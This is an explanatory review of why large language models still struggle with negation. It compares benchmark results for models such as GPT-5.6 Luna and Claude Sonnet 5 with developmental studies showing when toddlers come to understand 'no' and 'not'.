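# Why large language models still under-perform on negation when children acquire it early in development

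## What negation is and how understanding of it is measured

Words such as "not" and "no" express negation. Every human language has a way to negate, but animal communication has none, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015). In *What Do You Mean, No?*, Feiman, Mody and colleagues (2017) tested children's understanding of negation by hiding a ball in either a bucket or a truck and giving clues such as "It's not in the bucket". Children past the age of two worked out that the ball was in the truck and looked there.

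Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write essays and working software, but they may answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. When the models answered an ordinary question correctly, they gave the same answer to its negated version 37 to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

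Whether toddlers can do something that large language models cannot depends on what counts as understanding negation and on how researchers test for it.

### Reversing a statement

In *The development of negation in language and thought*, McDermott-Hinman and Feiman define negation as the logical operator that reverses the truth value of a statement. If "the ball is red" is true, "the ball is not red" is false, and vice versa. This is called truth-functional negation because the truth of the new statement depends only on the truth of the original.

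A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and they cannot both be false. The second condition is harder to meet. "The ball is red" and "the ball is blue" cannot both be true, but both are false if the ball is green. Philosophers call such statements contraries. Someone who grasps only that red excludes blue understands only part of negation.

The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence whose meaning it changes. Scope is often ambiguous. For example, "Everybody didn't leave" can mean that nobody left or that some people stayed. Word order sometimes resolves the ambiguity. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "With no job will I be happy" means that no job would make the speaker happy, while "With no job I will be happy" means that the speaker would be happy without a job.

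English also has many ways to negate. Take a door:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| "not" | The door is not locked. |
| "n't" | The door isn't locked. |
| "no" | No door is locked. |
| "never" | The door is never locked. |
| affix | The door is unlocked. |
| negative verb | She failed to lock the door. She denied locking it. |

These forms of negation differ in meaning. "Never" adds a claim about time. "Failed" implies that the door stayed unlocked, whereas "denied" only reports what she said, and she may be lying. An affix often produces a contrary, so a person who isn't wise need not be unwise. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues also count exceptions ("besides") and antonym pairs such as "fast" and "slow". Most of the research on children concerns plain "no" and "not".

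### What a toddler's "no" may mean

Researchers sort children's early negation by use, and three uses recur: rejection, nonexistence and denial. A child who says "No!" and pushes away a spoon is rejecting it, not reversing the truth of a statement. A child who says "No more juice" over an empty cup is commenting on nonexistence. A child who says "That's not a dog" to an adult who has just called a cat a dog is denying that the adult's statement is true.

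Denial clearly requires the truth-functional concept, but rejection might not. A child who rejects carrots may simply dislike them, and dislike is only a contrary of liking, since the child could also be indifferent. Some languages have separate words for these uses. Tagalog uses *hindi* for truth-functional negation, *ayaw* for rejection and *wala* for nonexistence. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman also cite a review of 95 languages, 42 of which use entirely different forms for nonexistence and truth-functional negation. They take this as a sign that the uses may reflect distinct concepts.

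They also warn against inferring a child's concept of negation directly from how the child uses it. In "I do not want a cookie", "not" has its ordinary truth-functional meaning, and the situation makes the sentence a refusal. So a toddler who uses negation only to refuse things might have the full concept but little occasion to show it.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

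The model gets these probabilities from training. In the first stage, pretraining, it predicts the next token across a very large collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that came next a little more probable. This procedure treats "not" like any other token. Developers then usually train the model further on instructions and good replies to them, so that it answers questions rather than just continuing text.

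Nearly all current models are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. Models need this to process negation, because "not" contributes little until it is combined with whatever it negates. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces this movement in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In a prompt such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", early attention layers carry information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". Middle layers then carry the combined meaning to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

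Many recent models can also reason in text before they answer. Such a model might write that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but the question excludes it, so Paris is an acceptable answer. It then predicts its final answer from text that includes this reasoning. A test that scores the next token doesn't let the model do this, so interpreting any result requires knowing whether the model could reason first.

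### Tests for models

In the simplest test, the researcher gives the model an unfinished sentence, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", and compares the probabilities of a right and a wrong continuation. Zhou and colleagues report "bird" as a typical wrong continuation.

Open questions are harder to score, because almost every city on Earth is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?". Yoon and colleagues check, in order, whether the model answered the ordinary question correctly, whether its answer changed once the question contained a negation, and whether the new answer was the right kind of thing (in this case, a city). The second check gives the answer change rate. If a model gets 50 ordinary questions right and gives a different answer to 30 of them under negation, its rate is 60%. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the answers, which is a slight concern because it was also one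 of the models tested. But three of the researchers labelled 240 examples by hand, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict in 96% of decisions.

Other tests have the model judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A poodle is in the park" implies "A dog is in the park". With "no", the implication reverses. "No dog is in the park" implies "No poodle is in the park", but the absence of poodles doesn't rule out other dogs. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) takes inferences without negation and negates the question in several ways, to test whether a model that judged the original correctly still does. Accuracy differed dramatically between questions negated with a prefix and those negated with "not", even where the two meant the same.

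Each of these formats works best with negated pairs, which are two prompts that are identical except that one contains a negation. Without the pair, a model can be right by luck. For example, a model that misidentifies Barcelona as the capital of Spain might ignore the negation and still answer correctly when asked which city is not the capital. Scoring the negated question only when the model has answered the original correctly removes such cases. Pairs also make it harder to pass by guessing. Petcu and colleagues test search systems with two queries, one with a negation and one without, and two documents, each of which answers one of the queries. The system passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time.

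Good pairs are hard to write. Yoon and colleagues built 126,756 of them using rules and discarded 17%, mostly because the negation did not have the intended scope. "Never" caused 84% of the scope failures. For example, "What is never the capital of India?" seems to be about history. When the three researchers judged scope themselves on a sample, they all agreed only 77% of the time.

### Right answers and shifts in the right direction

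A model can respond to "not" and still get the answer wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model chooses between just two continuations:

| Prompt | "bird" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| An animal that can fly is a … | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| An animal that cannot fly is a … | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The negation reduces "bird" from nine times as probable as "dog" to only one and a half times as probable. But "bird" is still the most probable word, so the model's answer to the second prompt is wrong.

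Zhou and colleagues measure both negative accuracy and sensitivity. Negative accuracy is the share of negated prompts on which the right answer gets a higher score than the wrong one. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which the negation moves the model's preference towards the answer that is right for the negated prompt. In the example, the probability of "dog" divided by the probability of "bird" rises from 0.11 on the positive prompt to 0.67 on the negated one. The pair counts towards sensitivity because the ratio rises, but not towards negative accuracy because the ratio is still below 1. A model that behaved this way on every pair would score 100% on sensitivity and 0% on negative accuracy.

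Real models show a milder version of the same split. Zhou and colleagues tested six open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, and found negative accuracies around 50% and sensitivities above 95%. They scored each model on its next token, so the models did no reasoning beforehand.

A sensitivity of 95% means the models are clearly registering the "not", since only about half of the shifts would go the right way if negation shifted preferences at random. But it is a low bar, because a fall from 0.90 to 0.89 counts just as much as a fall from 0.90 to 0.10, even though a user who reads only the answer still sees "bird" after the smaller fall. The answer change rate misses any shift too small to change the answer, so it would count the model in the example as having ignored the negation altogether.

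### Tests for children

Nobody can read probabilities out of a two-year-old, so developmental psychologists rely on what children say, where they look and what they do.

The cheapest method is to ask parents. Marchman and Dale (2023), in *The MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories*, describe a standard set of checklists on which parents mark the words their child says and, for children of 8 to 18 months, the words the child understands. Picking words from a list is easier than recalling them from memory. An open database, Wordbank, holds more than 80,000 completed forms in 38 languages. Evidence of this kind supports the finding that two thirds of English-learning children say "no" by 17 months. But a tick beside "no" records only that the child says the word, not what the child means by it.

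Recorded speech is better evidence of what children mean. In *The road to negation*, Çabuk-Ballı, Küntay and colleagues (2025) used recordings of ten two-year-olds, two for each of five very different languages, and sorted their negative utterances by function. This sorting is the weak point, because a lone "no" is easy to recognise as a refusal when the child obviously does not want what is offered, but much harder to recognise as a denial. Some of the apparent delay in denial could therefore arise because coders miss early examples.

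Looking-time studies measure comprehension. Reuter, Feiman and Snedeker (2018), in *Getting to No*, told children a story in which the cartoon character DW breaks one plate and nearly breaks another. With both plates on the screen, the child then heard that DW "broke" or "didn't break" one of them, while an eye tracker recorded which plate the child was looking at. The measure is the difference in looking between the two sentences, so it is closer to a measure of sensitivity than of accuracy. The children also touched a plate at the end, which gave a right or wrong answer.

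Adults find negative sentences easier when someone might have expected the positive one, a condition known as plausible denial. For example, "The whale is not a fish" is a natural thing to say, but "The whale is not a bird" is odd. The near-accident is meant to create this condition, because a listener might expect a plate that nearly broke to have broken.

Gaze needs careful interpretation, though. *Grasping the Alternative* describes an experiment in which adults, given two possible objects, looked at the negated one before the correct one. An early glance at the wrong picture may therefore be a step towards understanding, although other studies of adults suggest that this step is not always necessary.

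In the search task, such as the bucket-and-truck experiment, the child has to act on the sentence. Twenty-month-olds are too young to succeed with the spoken clue, but they succeeded in a control condition where Feiman and colleagues showed them whether a container held the ball. They could therefore avoid an empty container, and their difficulty was with the sentence, or perhaps with the thought it expresses.

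### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four main explanations of why models do poorly on negation. The training text may contain too few negative sentences, or too few of the kind that would let a learner work out what "not" does. Models may lack grounding, the link between words and the things, events and intentions they are used to talk about, which a child gets from living among speakers. The network and its training objective may favour shortcuts, rules that often give the right answer without requiring the intended ability, such as naming whatever usually goes with "capital of Spain". Finally, the tests may exaggerate the failure by using strange questions without context and scoring the first thing the model produces.

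## Where language models fail on negation, and by how much

How badly language models handle negation depends heavily on the task. Models from around 2020 mostly completed a negated sentence as if the "not" were absent. The best models from 2025 can pick out the correct negation of a long sentence more than 90% of the time. But when a question is negated, two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, still repeat their original answer 40 to 52% of the time.

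### The first tests, 2020 to 2023

The earliest results concern BERT and related models, which fill in a blank in a sentence using the words on both sides of it. Ettinger (2020) and Kassner and Schütze (2020) gave these models statements with a word missing, some of them negated. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that both studies found the models insensitive to negation.

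Kassner and Schütze subtitled their paper "Birds can talk, but cannot fly". A model that has often read that birds fly may also complete "Birds cannot" with "fly". The "talk" in the subtitle refers to another weakness, the models' tendency to repeat words that had appeared just before the blank.

By 2023, several groups had tested whether much larger models still had trouble with negation. García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) built a test of about 400,000 sentences. According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, they found that models relied on superficial cues, and that training on such sentences helped but did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked models negated questions and found that accuracy did not simply rise with model size.

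Truong and colleagues tested models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The largest were GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions.

Some of their prompts were unfinished statements such as "An expectorant isn't a type of". Each of the 3,360 prompts came with a list of wrong completions, in this case words like "medicine". The researchers took a model's most probable guesses and calculated the share of their combined probability that fell on wrong words. If the top two guesses were "medicine" at 0.3 and "fruit" at 0.1, for example, the error score would be 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 0.75.

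Actual scores were much lower than that, but they got worse as models grew, rising from 0.083 for a model with 6 billion parameters to 0.172 for GPT-3 and 0.195 for InstructGPT. Errors also rose sharply when the prompt began with the true statement ("An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of"). A reader would find this version easier because it supplies the word to avoid, but the models tended to repeat that word.

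The researchers also tested inference, using five sets of sentence pairs in which negation mattered to the answer. GPT-3 was at or near chance on four of them. InstructGPT was well above chance on four, with accuracies between 55% and 77%, and it improved when the researchers stated in the prompt that the question required reasoning about negation.

InstructGPT failed on the set that tests whether a model can reverse implications under negation, for example by recognising that someone who doesn't own a dog may still own a mammal. It got 47% of these right, compared with 50% for guessing, and the hint about negation lowered its score to 40%. Truong and colleagues suggest that the model had learned that dogs are animals and applied this while ignoring the "not".

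They warned that their results might not hold for newer models, because ChatGPT, which was new at the time, did well on a small number of their hardest examples.

### Does size help?

Truong and colleagues (2023) concluded that larger models are less sensitive to negation, but Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues reported in *Negation: A Pink Elephant in the Large Language Models' Room?* (2025) that larger models generally handle it better.

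The researchers gave each model a premise and a hypothesis and asked whether the hypothesis followed. Each hypothesis had two versions, one with the main verb negated. For a premise about a man asleep on a bench, the hypotheses might be "A man is sleeping" and "A man isn't sleeping". The researchers removed cases where neither version followed from the premise, so exactly one always did. The model had to answer "True" or "False" without reasoning first.

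A model should always give opposite answers to the two versions in each pair. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so for 38 to 65% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the language. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 71 to 90%, and the 72-billion-parameter model reached 70 to 93%, so most of the gain came between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. But a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters did worse than one with 12 billion on four of the eight datasets.

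There are several differences between the two studies, and some of them matter more than others.

Language probably doesn't explain the difference. Truong and colleagues used only English, while Vrabcová and colleagues used English, Czech, German and Ukrainian, but the largest Llama and Qwen models beat the smallest ones on every dataset, including the English ones. The evidence is unclear on whether models handle negation worse in some languages than in others. Vrabcová and colleagues call robustness to negation language-dependent in the abstract of their 2025 paper, but in the results section they describe the differences between languages as not statistically significant. They also relied on machine translation, which turned "A man isn't eating pb and j" into a Ukrainian sentence about ice cream with soy beans.

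The difference in training matters more. Truong and colleagues found their trend mostly in models that had only been pretrained, whereas every model in the 2025 study had also been trained to follow instructions. The improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT on inference shows how much difference instruction training can make.

It can't be the full explanation, though, because InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 at completing statements. The task also matters. In an inference test, the premise supplies the facts, and the model only has to compare two sentences. To complete "An expectorant isn't a type of", the model has to use information about expectorants from its training while avoiding the most obvious word.

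The error score for that task also depends on factual knowledge, not just on how well a model handles negation. A small model may avoid "medicine" because it hasn't learned what an expectorant is. Larger models learn more facts, so they are more likely to predict "medicine" with or without the "not", and the error score rises even if they handle negation no worse. Truong and colleagues connect the trend to larger models memorising more of their training text.

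A fairer comparison counts only questions the model can answer in their ordinary form. Yoon and colleagues did this in 2026 with three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The answer change rate was 39.1% for the model with 4 billion parameters, 47.4% for the 12-billion model and 62.6% for the 27-billion model. The improvement was again uneven, and the middle model did worse than the smallest on one of the six sets of questions. But on this evidence larger models tend to handle negation better, and the opposite trend in 2023 was probably due in large part to how the researchers measured it.

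### Repeating the original answer

The benchmark that Yoon and colleagues published in October 2026 is the most direct test of whether a model will drop an answer that a negation rules out. It contains 105,048 negated pairs, about half of which they set aside for the final scores. The questions come from six existing benchmarks:

- PopQA and RippleEdits ask about facts, such as capital cities and people's occupations.
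- PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds require reasoning over documents about invented people.
- GQA and PTR ask about pictures, for example the colour of a shirt.

The negations are "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". The table gives the results for all eight models. Two of them cannot process pictures, so the last column averages only the four text benchmarks to compare every model on the same tasks.

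| Model | Ordinary questions answered correctly | Answer change rate, all questions | Answer change rate, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 45.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | – | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
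| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | – | 28.9% |

The two commercial models answered more of the ordinary questions correctly than the other models did, but neither had the highest answer change rate. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer less often than Qwen3.5, a 9-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. So doing well on the original questions doesn't guarantee doing well on their negations. The comparison is imperfect because each model's rate covers only the questions it originally got right, so a model that answers more questions correctly is also tested on the negations of harder ones.

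When the models did change their answers, between 87% and 98% of the new answers belonged to the same category as the original, such as another city or another colour. The models could come up with alternatives but had trouble ruling out the original answer.

Memorised facts can't account for all of the failures. A model has seen "Madrid" next to "capital of Spain" thousands of times, and that association may be too strong for a "not" to overcome. But models also repeat their answers when the questions are about invented people and the answers have to be found in documents they have just received. On SynthWorlds, GPT-5.6 Luna changed only 31.6% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 5 only 34.9%, the lowest rate for each model across the six benchmarks. These figures are imprecise because SynthWorlds has only 840 pairs in total. Claude Sonnet 5 also did much better on PhantomWiki, which uses invented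 people too, changing 67.0% of its answers.

Yoon and colleagues found that when the six open-weight models should have excluded their original answers, they repeated the confident ones more often than the less confident ones, although the strength of the effect varied between models. Confidence was measured by the probability that a model gave to the words of its original answer. The finding is surprising because a model that is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain might be expected to be especially good at excluding it. The researchers do not report this analysis for GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5.

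Models also tend to have default answers to negated questions. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked for a city that is not the capital of a given country would be right for almost every country but wrong for France. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 53.2% of the time when its default differed from the original answer, and 34.2% of the time when the two were the same. The difference was in the same direction in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark. Some apparent successes may therefore come from a default answer that happens to be acceptable, in which case the overall answer change rate would overstate how well models handle negation.

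Yoon and colleagues don't give a reasoning setting for GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5 in their description of the evaluation, so it is unclear how far these results would hold if the models could reason first. The scores show how the models performed in this evaluation, which may not be the best they can do.

### Recognising the negation of a sentence

Models look much better when they only have to recognise a negation. In *Thunder-NUBench*, So, Lee and colleagues (2025) give a model a sentence and four possible negations of it, only one of which reverses the truth value of the whole sentence. Here is a shortened version of one of their examples, in which base pairs are the units of DNA:

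| Option | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | Chromosome 2 is the second-largest human chromosome, with over 242 million base pairs. |
| Correct negation | Chromosome 2 isn't the second-largest human chromosome, with over 242 million base pairs. |
| Local negation | Chromosome 2 is the second-largest human chromosome, which doesn't have over 242 million base pairs. |
| Contradiction | Chromosome 2 is the smallest human chromosome, with under 50 million base pairs. |
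| Paraphrase | Chromosome 2, with its 242 million or more base pairs, is the second-biggest in humans. |

The local negation contains a "not", but it negates only the clause about base pairs. The contradiction is only a contrary of the original, since both would be false if chromosome 2 were the third-largest. A model that relies only on the presence of a "not", or only on a conflict with the original, will sometimes choose wrongly.

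The test has 1,261 such questions, and guessing would score 25%. Models had to answer with only the letter of their choice. GPT-4.1 scored 93.6% with step-by-step instructions on how to negate a sentence and 88.1% with only a brief definition of negation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.5% and 87.6%. Smaller models did far worse. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.4% with the detailed instructions, and the Qwen3 models ranged from 34.2% at 0.6 billion parameters to 76.1% at 32 billion.

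So and colleagues gave 50 of the questions, with the same detailed instructions, to 11 adults who were native or highly proficient English speakers. The adults averaged 78%, with individual scores from 58% to 96%. The two best models did better than the average adult.

The sample is small, and some of the adults' mistakes may be disagreements with the test. For example, the instructions define the negation of "If A, then B" as "A and not B". This is standard in elementary logic, but English speakers may not deny conditionals that way. Someone who denies that Anna will be angry if Ben is late doesn't have to think Ben will be late.

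Most of the models' errors were local negations, which negate only part of a sentence. Llama 3.1 8B had particular trouble with sentences that had two main clauses. The negation of "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" is that he failed to do at least one of them. For sentences like this, Llama chose an option that negated just one of the clauses 56% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

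Writing a negation seems harder than recognising one. The language models that So and colleagues tried often negated only part of a sentence, even when explicitly asked to negate the whole, so the researchers wrote the correct and local negations by hand.

When the researchers added ten worked examples to the detailed instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 82.5%. In the run they analysed in detail, the model gave 150 answers in the wrong format, which they counted as errors. These are enough to account for the whole drop, so the lower score doesn't show that the examples confused the model about negation.

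### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

The July 2026 benchmark *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* uses short arguments about what is possible, probable or certain. For example, a model might be told that Savir must be at the party, then asked whether it is correct that Savir will probably be there. The right answer is yes, but it changes to no if the question uses "incorrect" instead of "correct".

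The researchers turned off reasoning wherever a model allowed it. They also asked some of the questions in two negated forms, one with "incorrect" or "invalid" and the other with "not correct" or "not valid". By their answer key the two forms mean the same thing, but the models' accuracy was very different:

| Model | "incorrect" or "invalid" | "not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% |
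| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% |
| All 29 models | 52.3% | 33.6% |

Guessing on yes-or-no questions would get 50%, so a model that scores 17.5% is consistently giving the answer that the key marks as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered yes to 23.5% of the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and to 84.5% of those with "not correct" or "not valid".

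A model that ignored the "not" would produce this pattern, but so would one that followed ordinary English usage. "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" can be a way of asking for agreement, and someone who agrees will say yes. The researchers acknowledge this ambiguity. The low scores in the last column are therefore weak evidence that models misunderstand "not". They do show that slightly rewording a question can reverse the answer, which is a problem in itself.

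The less ambiguous forms are better evidence. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 71.0% when the question began "Is it true that" and 58.4% when it began "Is it false that". It fell from 69.9% to 56.0% when "correct" was changed to "incorrect", and from 67.6% to 48.8% when "valid" was changed to "invalid". So a clear negation lowered these models' average accuracy by roughly 13 to 19 percentage points.

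Even this may be an overestimate, because some of the benchmark's expected answers are debatable. If we know only that Savir *might* be at the party, we can't conclude either that Savir will *probably* be there or that this is false. The benchmark nevertheless counts "yes" as the correct answer to "Is it false that it is probable?". Sound reasoning may therefore explain part of the drop in Gemma 4 31B's results on negated questions. The model, which had the highest overall accuracy, rejected 98.0% of invalid inferences when the question was positive, but gave the expected answer to only 37.2% of the negated versions.

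Many of the errors also have nothing to do with negation, because some models favor one answer. The smallest Qwen3 model answered yes to nearly everything, so it was right 99.7% of the time on valid inferences with a positive question and 3.0% of the time on invalid ones. To reveal this bias, the researchers scored each model separately on questions where the answer was yes and questions where it was no, and took the lower score. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50%, and 10 did when the researchers used only the questions without negation.

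### What the tests cover

None of these benchmarks includes the strongest models available in late 2026. The newest models they cover are GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which appear only in the benchmark by Yoon and colleagues. The benchmarks also don't compare the same model with and without reasoning, so they don't show how often the best current models fail when they reason before answering.

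Sentences with several negations have also had less attention. *Thunder-NUBench* leaves out double negation. The July 2026 benchmark includes some, such as whether it is "not probable" that Savir "will not be at the party", given that Savir will probably be there. Models answered 57.8% of these questions correctly, compared with 74.3% when the premise was the same but the question was whether Savir *might* be there. The two questions differ in more than the number of negations, however. The same paper cites an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026), in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation.

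The failures fall into a few types, and stronger models don't avoid them all equally well:

| Type of failure | Example | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the original answer | Answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain | 52% of negated questions for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 (Yoon and colleagues) |
| Negating only part of the sentence (scope) | Denying the number of base pairs instead of the chromosome's rank | 75% of GPT-4.1's errors and 92% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's (So and colleagues) |
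| Confusing negation with contradiction | Choosing "the smallest" as the negation of "the second-largest" | 25% of GPT-4.1's errors and 8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's (So and colleagues) |
| Confusing negation with paraphrase | Choosing "the second-biggest" as the negation of "the second-largest" | 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and none of GPT-4.1's (So and colleagues) |
| Losing track of several negations | Misjudging whether it is "not probable" that someone "will not" come | 42% of such questions, averaged over 29 models without reasoning where possible (*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*) |

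## When children come to understand "no" and "not"

Most English-learning children say "no" before 18 months. They understand that "not" reverses a statement later, at 18 months in some experiments and not until 27 months in others. Only this understanding is relevant to the comparison with language models, because models can easily produce the word "not".

### The first "no"

"No" is among the ten words that 12-month-olds most commonly say, according to parental reports cited by Reuter and colleagues, and more than 95% of children say it by 24 months. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman point out that at 17 months, when two thirds of children say "no", the average child says only about 40 words. In the reports that Feiman and colleagues used in 2017, over half of children said "no" at 15 months, but it took until 27 months for half to say "not".

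Toddlers mostly use their first "no" to refuse things. Three classic studies of children's speech tried to establish the order in which other uses follow. Szabó and Kovács (2025), in *Do early meanings of negation map onto a fully-fledged negation concept in infancy?*, summarise them as follows:

| Study | What the researcher counted | Order of emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom (1970) | Utterances of more than one word | Nonexistence, rejection, denial |
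| Pea (1980) | Gestures and single words as well | Rejection, self-prohibition, disappearance, unfulfilled expectation, denial |
| Choi (1988) | Speech in English, French and Korean | Nonexistence, prohibition, rejection and failure, then denial |

Self-prohibition is a child saying "no" to itself, for example while reaching for something forbidden. Failure covers remarks such as "This doesn't go in there".

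The studies disagree about whether rejection or nonexistence comes first, partly because they differ in what they count. Bloom also observed that children reject things with a bare "no" before they produce any longer negative utterance. If single words count, rejection comes first in Bloom and Pea, and nonexistence comes first only in Choi. The studies also use different categories. Pea separates disappearance from unfulfilled expectation, while Bloom has one category for things that are absent when the child expected them.

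All three studies place denial after rejection and nonexistence. Pea found that rejection appeared between 10 and 13 months, nonexistence between 13 and 19 months, and the first denials between 19 and 23 months. Other studies find that children don't regularly deny statements until 24 to 30 months.

### How much depends on the language

Most research on these orders has concerned English and other European languages. Çabuk-Ballı and colleagues compared children learning Chintang (a language spoken in Nepal), English, Indonesian, Sesotho and Turkish, and found no timetable that fitted all five.

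The two children learning Chintang used negation almost entirely to reject things when the recordings began, just after their second birthdays. Over the next year, denials became more common and rejections less so. The English-learning children made denials at a fairly steady rate throughout. Rejection became less common in every language except Turkish, where it increased. The researchers suspect that this increase reflects what the children happened to be doing in the last recordings.

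The children also heard different amounts and kinds of negation. English-speaking adults addressed more denials to children than the others did. They used fewer prohibitions, perhaps because they prefer commands like "Stop doing that!" Chintang-speaking adults used the least negation of any kind with children. Children tended to use the kinds of negation that adults used with them. But with only two children per language, it is hard to tell the habits of a language community from those of a family.

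Two-year-olds made denials in all five languages. This conflicts less with earlier findings that denial develops late than Çabuk-Ballı and colleagues suggest, because their recordings start at the second birthday, and Bloom and Pea had both found denials at around that age or slightly before. The recordings are good evidence that the mix of uses varies with language and surroundings, but they start too late to show which use came first.

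### Searching for a hidden toy

In their bucket-and-truck experiments, Feiman and colleagues directly tested understanding in 221 children. Each child got four positive clues and four negative ones. For some children, the experimenter said "It's not in the bucket". For others, a parent asked "Is it in the bucket?" and the experimenter answered "No, it's not".

The table shows how often the children searched in the right container, where guessing would score 50%. Ranges cover separate groups of children.

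| Age | "It's not in the bucket" | "No, it's not" | Positive clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 38–42% | 35% | 59–74% |
| 24 months | 56–62% | 57% | 72–82% |
| 27 months | 66% | 79% | 77–79% |

The 20-month-olds did worse than chance on negative clues. They went to the bucket about as often after hearing that the ball was not there as after hearing that it was, much as a language model answers "Madrid" with or without the "not". Yet their parents reported that nearly all of them already said "no". The 24-month-olds no longer followed the negated clue to the wrong place, but as a group they were not reliably better than chance. Only the 27-month-olds clearly succeeded.

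The 20-month-olds could often resist a container they had just heard named. In the control condition, where they saw the empty container, they went to the other one 67% of the time, even though the experimenter also named the empty one ("Look at the bucket!"). This rose to 88% when the experimenter showed them the ball itself, so ruling a place out is itself difficult, even without negative words.

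Austin, Theakston and colleagues (2014), in *Young Children's Understanding of Denial*, had run a very similar test in Manchester with 126 children. One adult joined the child's team and asked a second adult where a block was: "Is it in the house?" The second adult looked inside and answered with a word, a full sentence or a head movement. At 21 months, children did not reliably search in the right place after any of these answers. At 24 months, they searched in the right place 82% of the time after hearing "No" and 80% of the time after hearing "It's not in the house" or "It's not in the bucket".

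Head shakes were harder to understand: 24-month-olds were right only 52% of the time after seeing one, and children didn't understand them reliably until 28 months. This is surprising because children start shaking their own heads at around 13 months. But toddlers usually shake their heads to refuse something, so they may learn that meaning before they learn that a head shake can also mean something is false.

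Austin and colleagues also concluded that children understand denials before affirmations, because the 24-month-olds passed the statistical test on "no" and "not" but failed it on "yes" and "It's in the bucket". Feiman and colleagues dispute this, and they seem to be right. Austin and colleagues had set a stricter threshold because they were making many comparisons, and some quite good scores fell short of it. Averaged over single words and sentences, the children in their study followed positive clues correctly 59%, 74% and 78% of the time at the three ages. The figures in the American experiments were 66%, 78% and 78%.

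More importantly, children in each study came to understand "no" and "not" at the same age, even though they start saying "no" about a year earlier. So whatever delays understanding probably affects both words.

### Success at 18 months

Studies using other methods have found that children understand negation much earlier. *Look! It is not a bamoule!* (de Carvalho et al., 2021) reports a French experiment in which researchers taught forty-eight 18-month-olds two invented words, *bamoule* for a penguin and *pirdaling* for turning cartwheels. The children then watched videos while hearing negative sentences. They looked for longer when they saw a penguin and heard the false sentence "It is not a bamoule!" Their looking did not change when they saw the penguin spinning and heard the true sentence "It is not pirdaling!"

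Infants tend to look longer at things that don't fit together, so the result suggests that they noticed the false sentence. The result is also hard to explain if they ignored the "not". Without it, the sentence about the penguin would have been true and the sentence about cartwheels false, so the children should have looked longer when they heard the one about cartwheels.

The same researchers gave 24-month-olds a harder task. The children saw a new cartoon character, and half heard "It's a bamoule!" while the other half heard "It's not a bamoule!". When later asked to find the bamoule, the children who had heard the positive sentence looked more at the familiar character than the others did. De Carvalho and Dautriche (2025), in *20-month-olds can use negative evidence while learning word meanings*, report that English-learning 20-month-olds can also use sentences like "This is not a danu"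 to narrow down what a new word means. The children who kept going to the wrong container in the bucket-and-truck experiments were also English-learning 20-month-olds.

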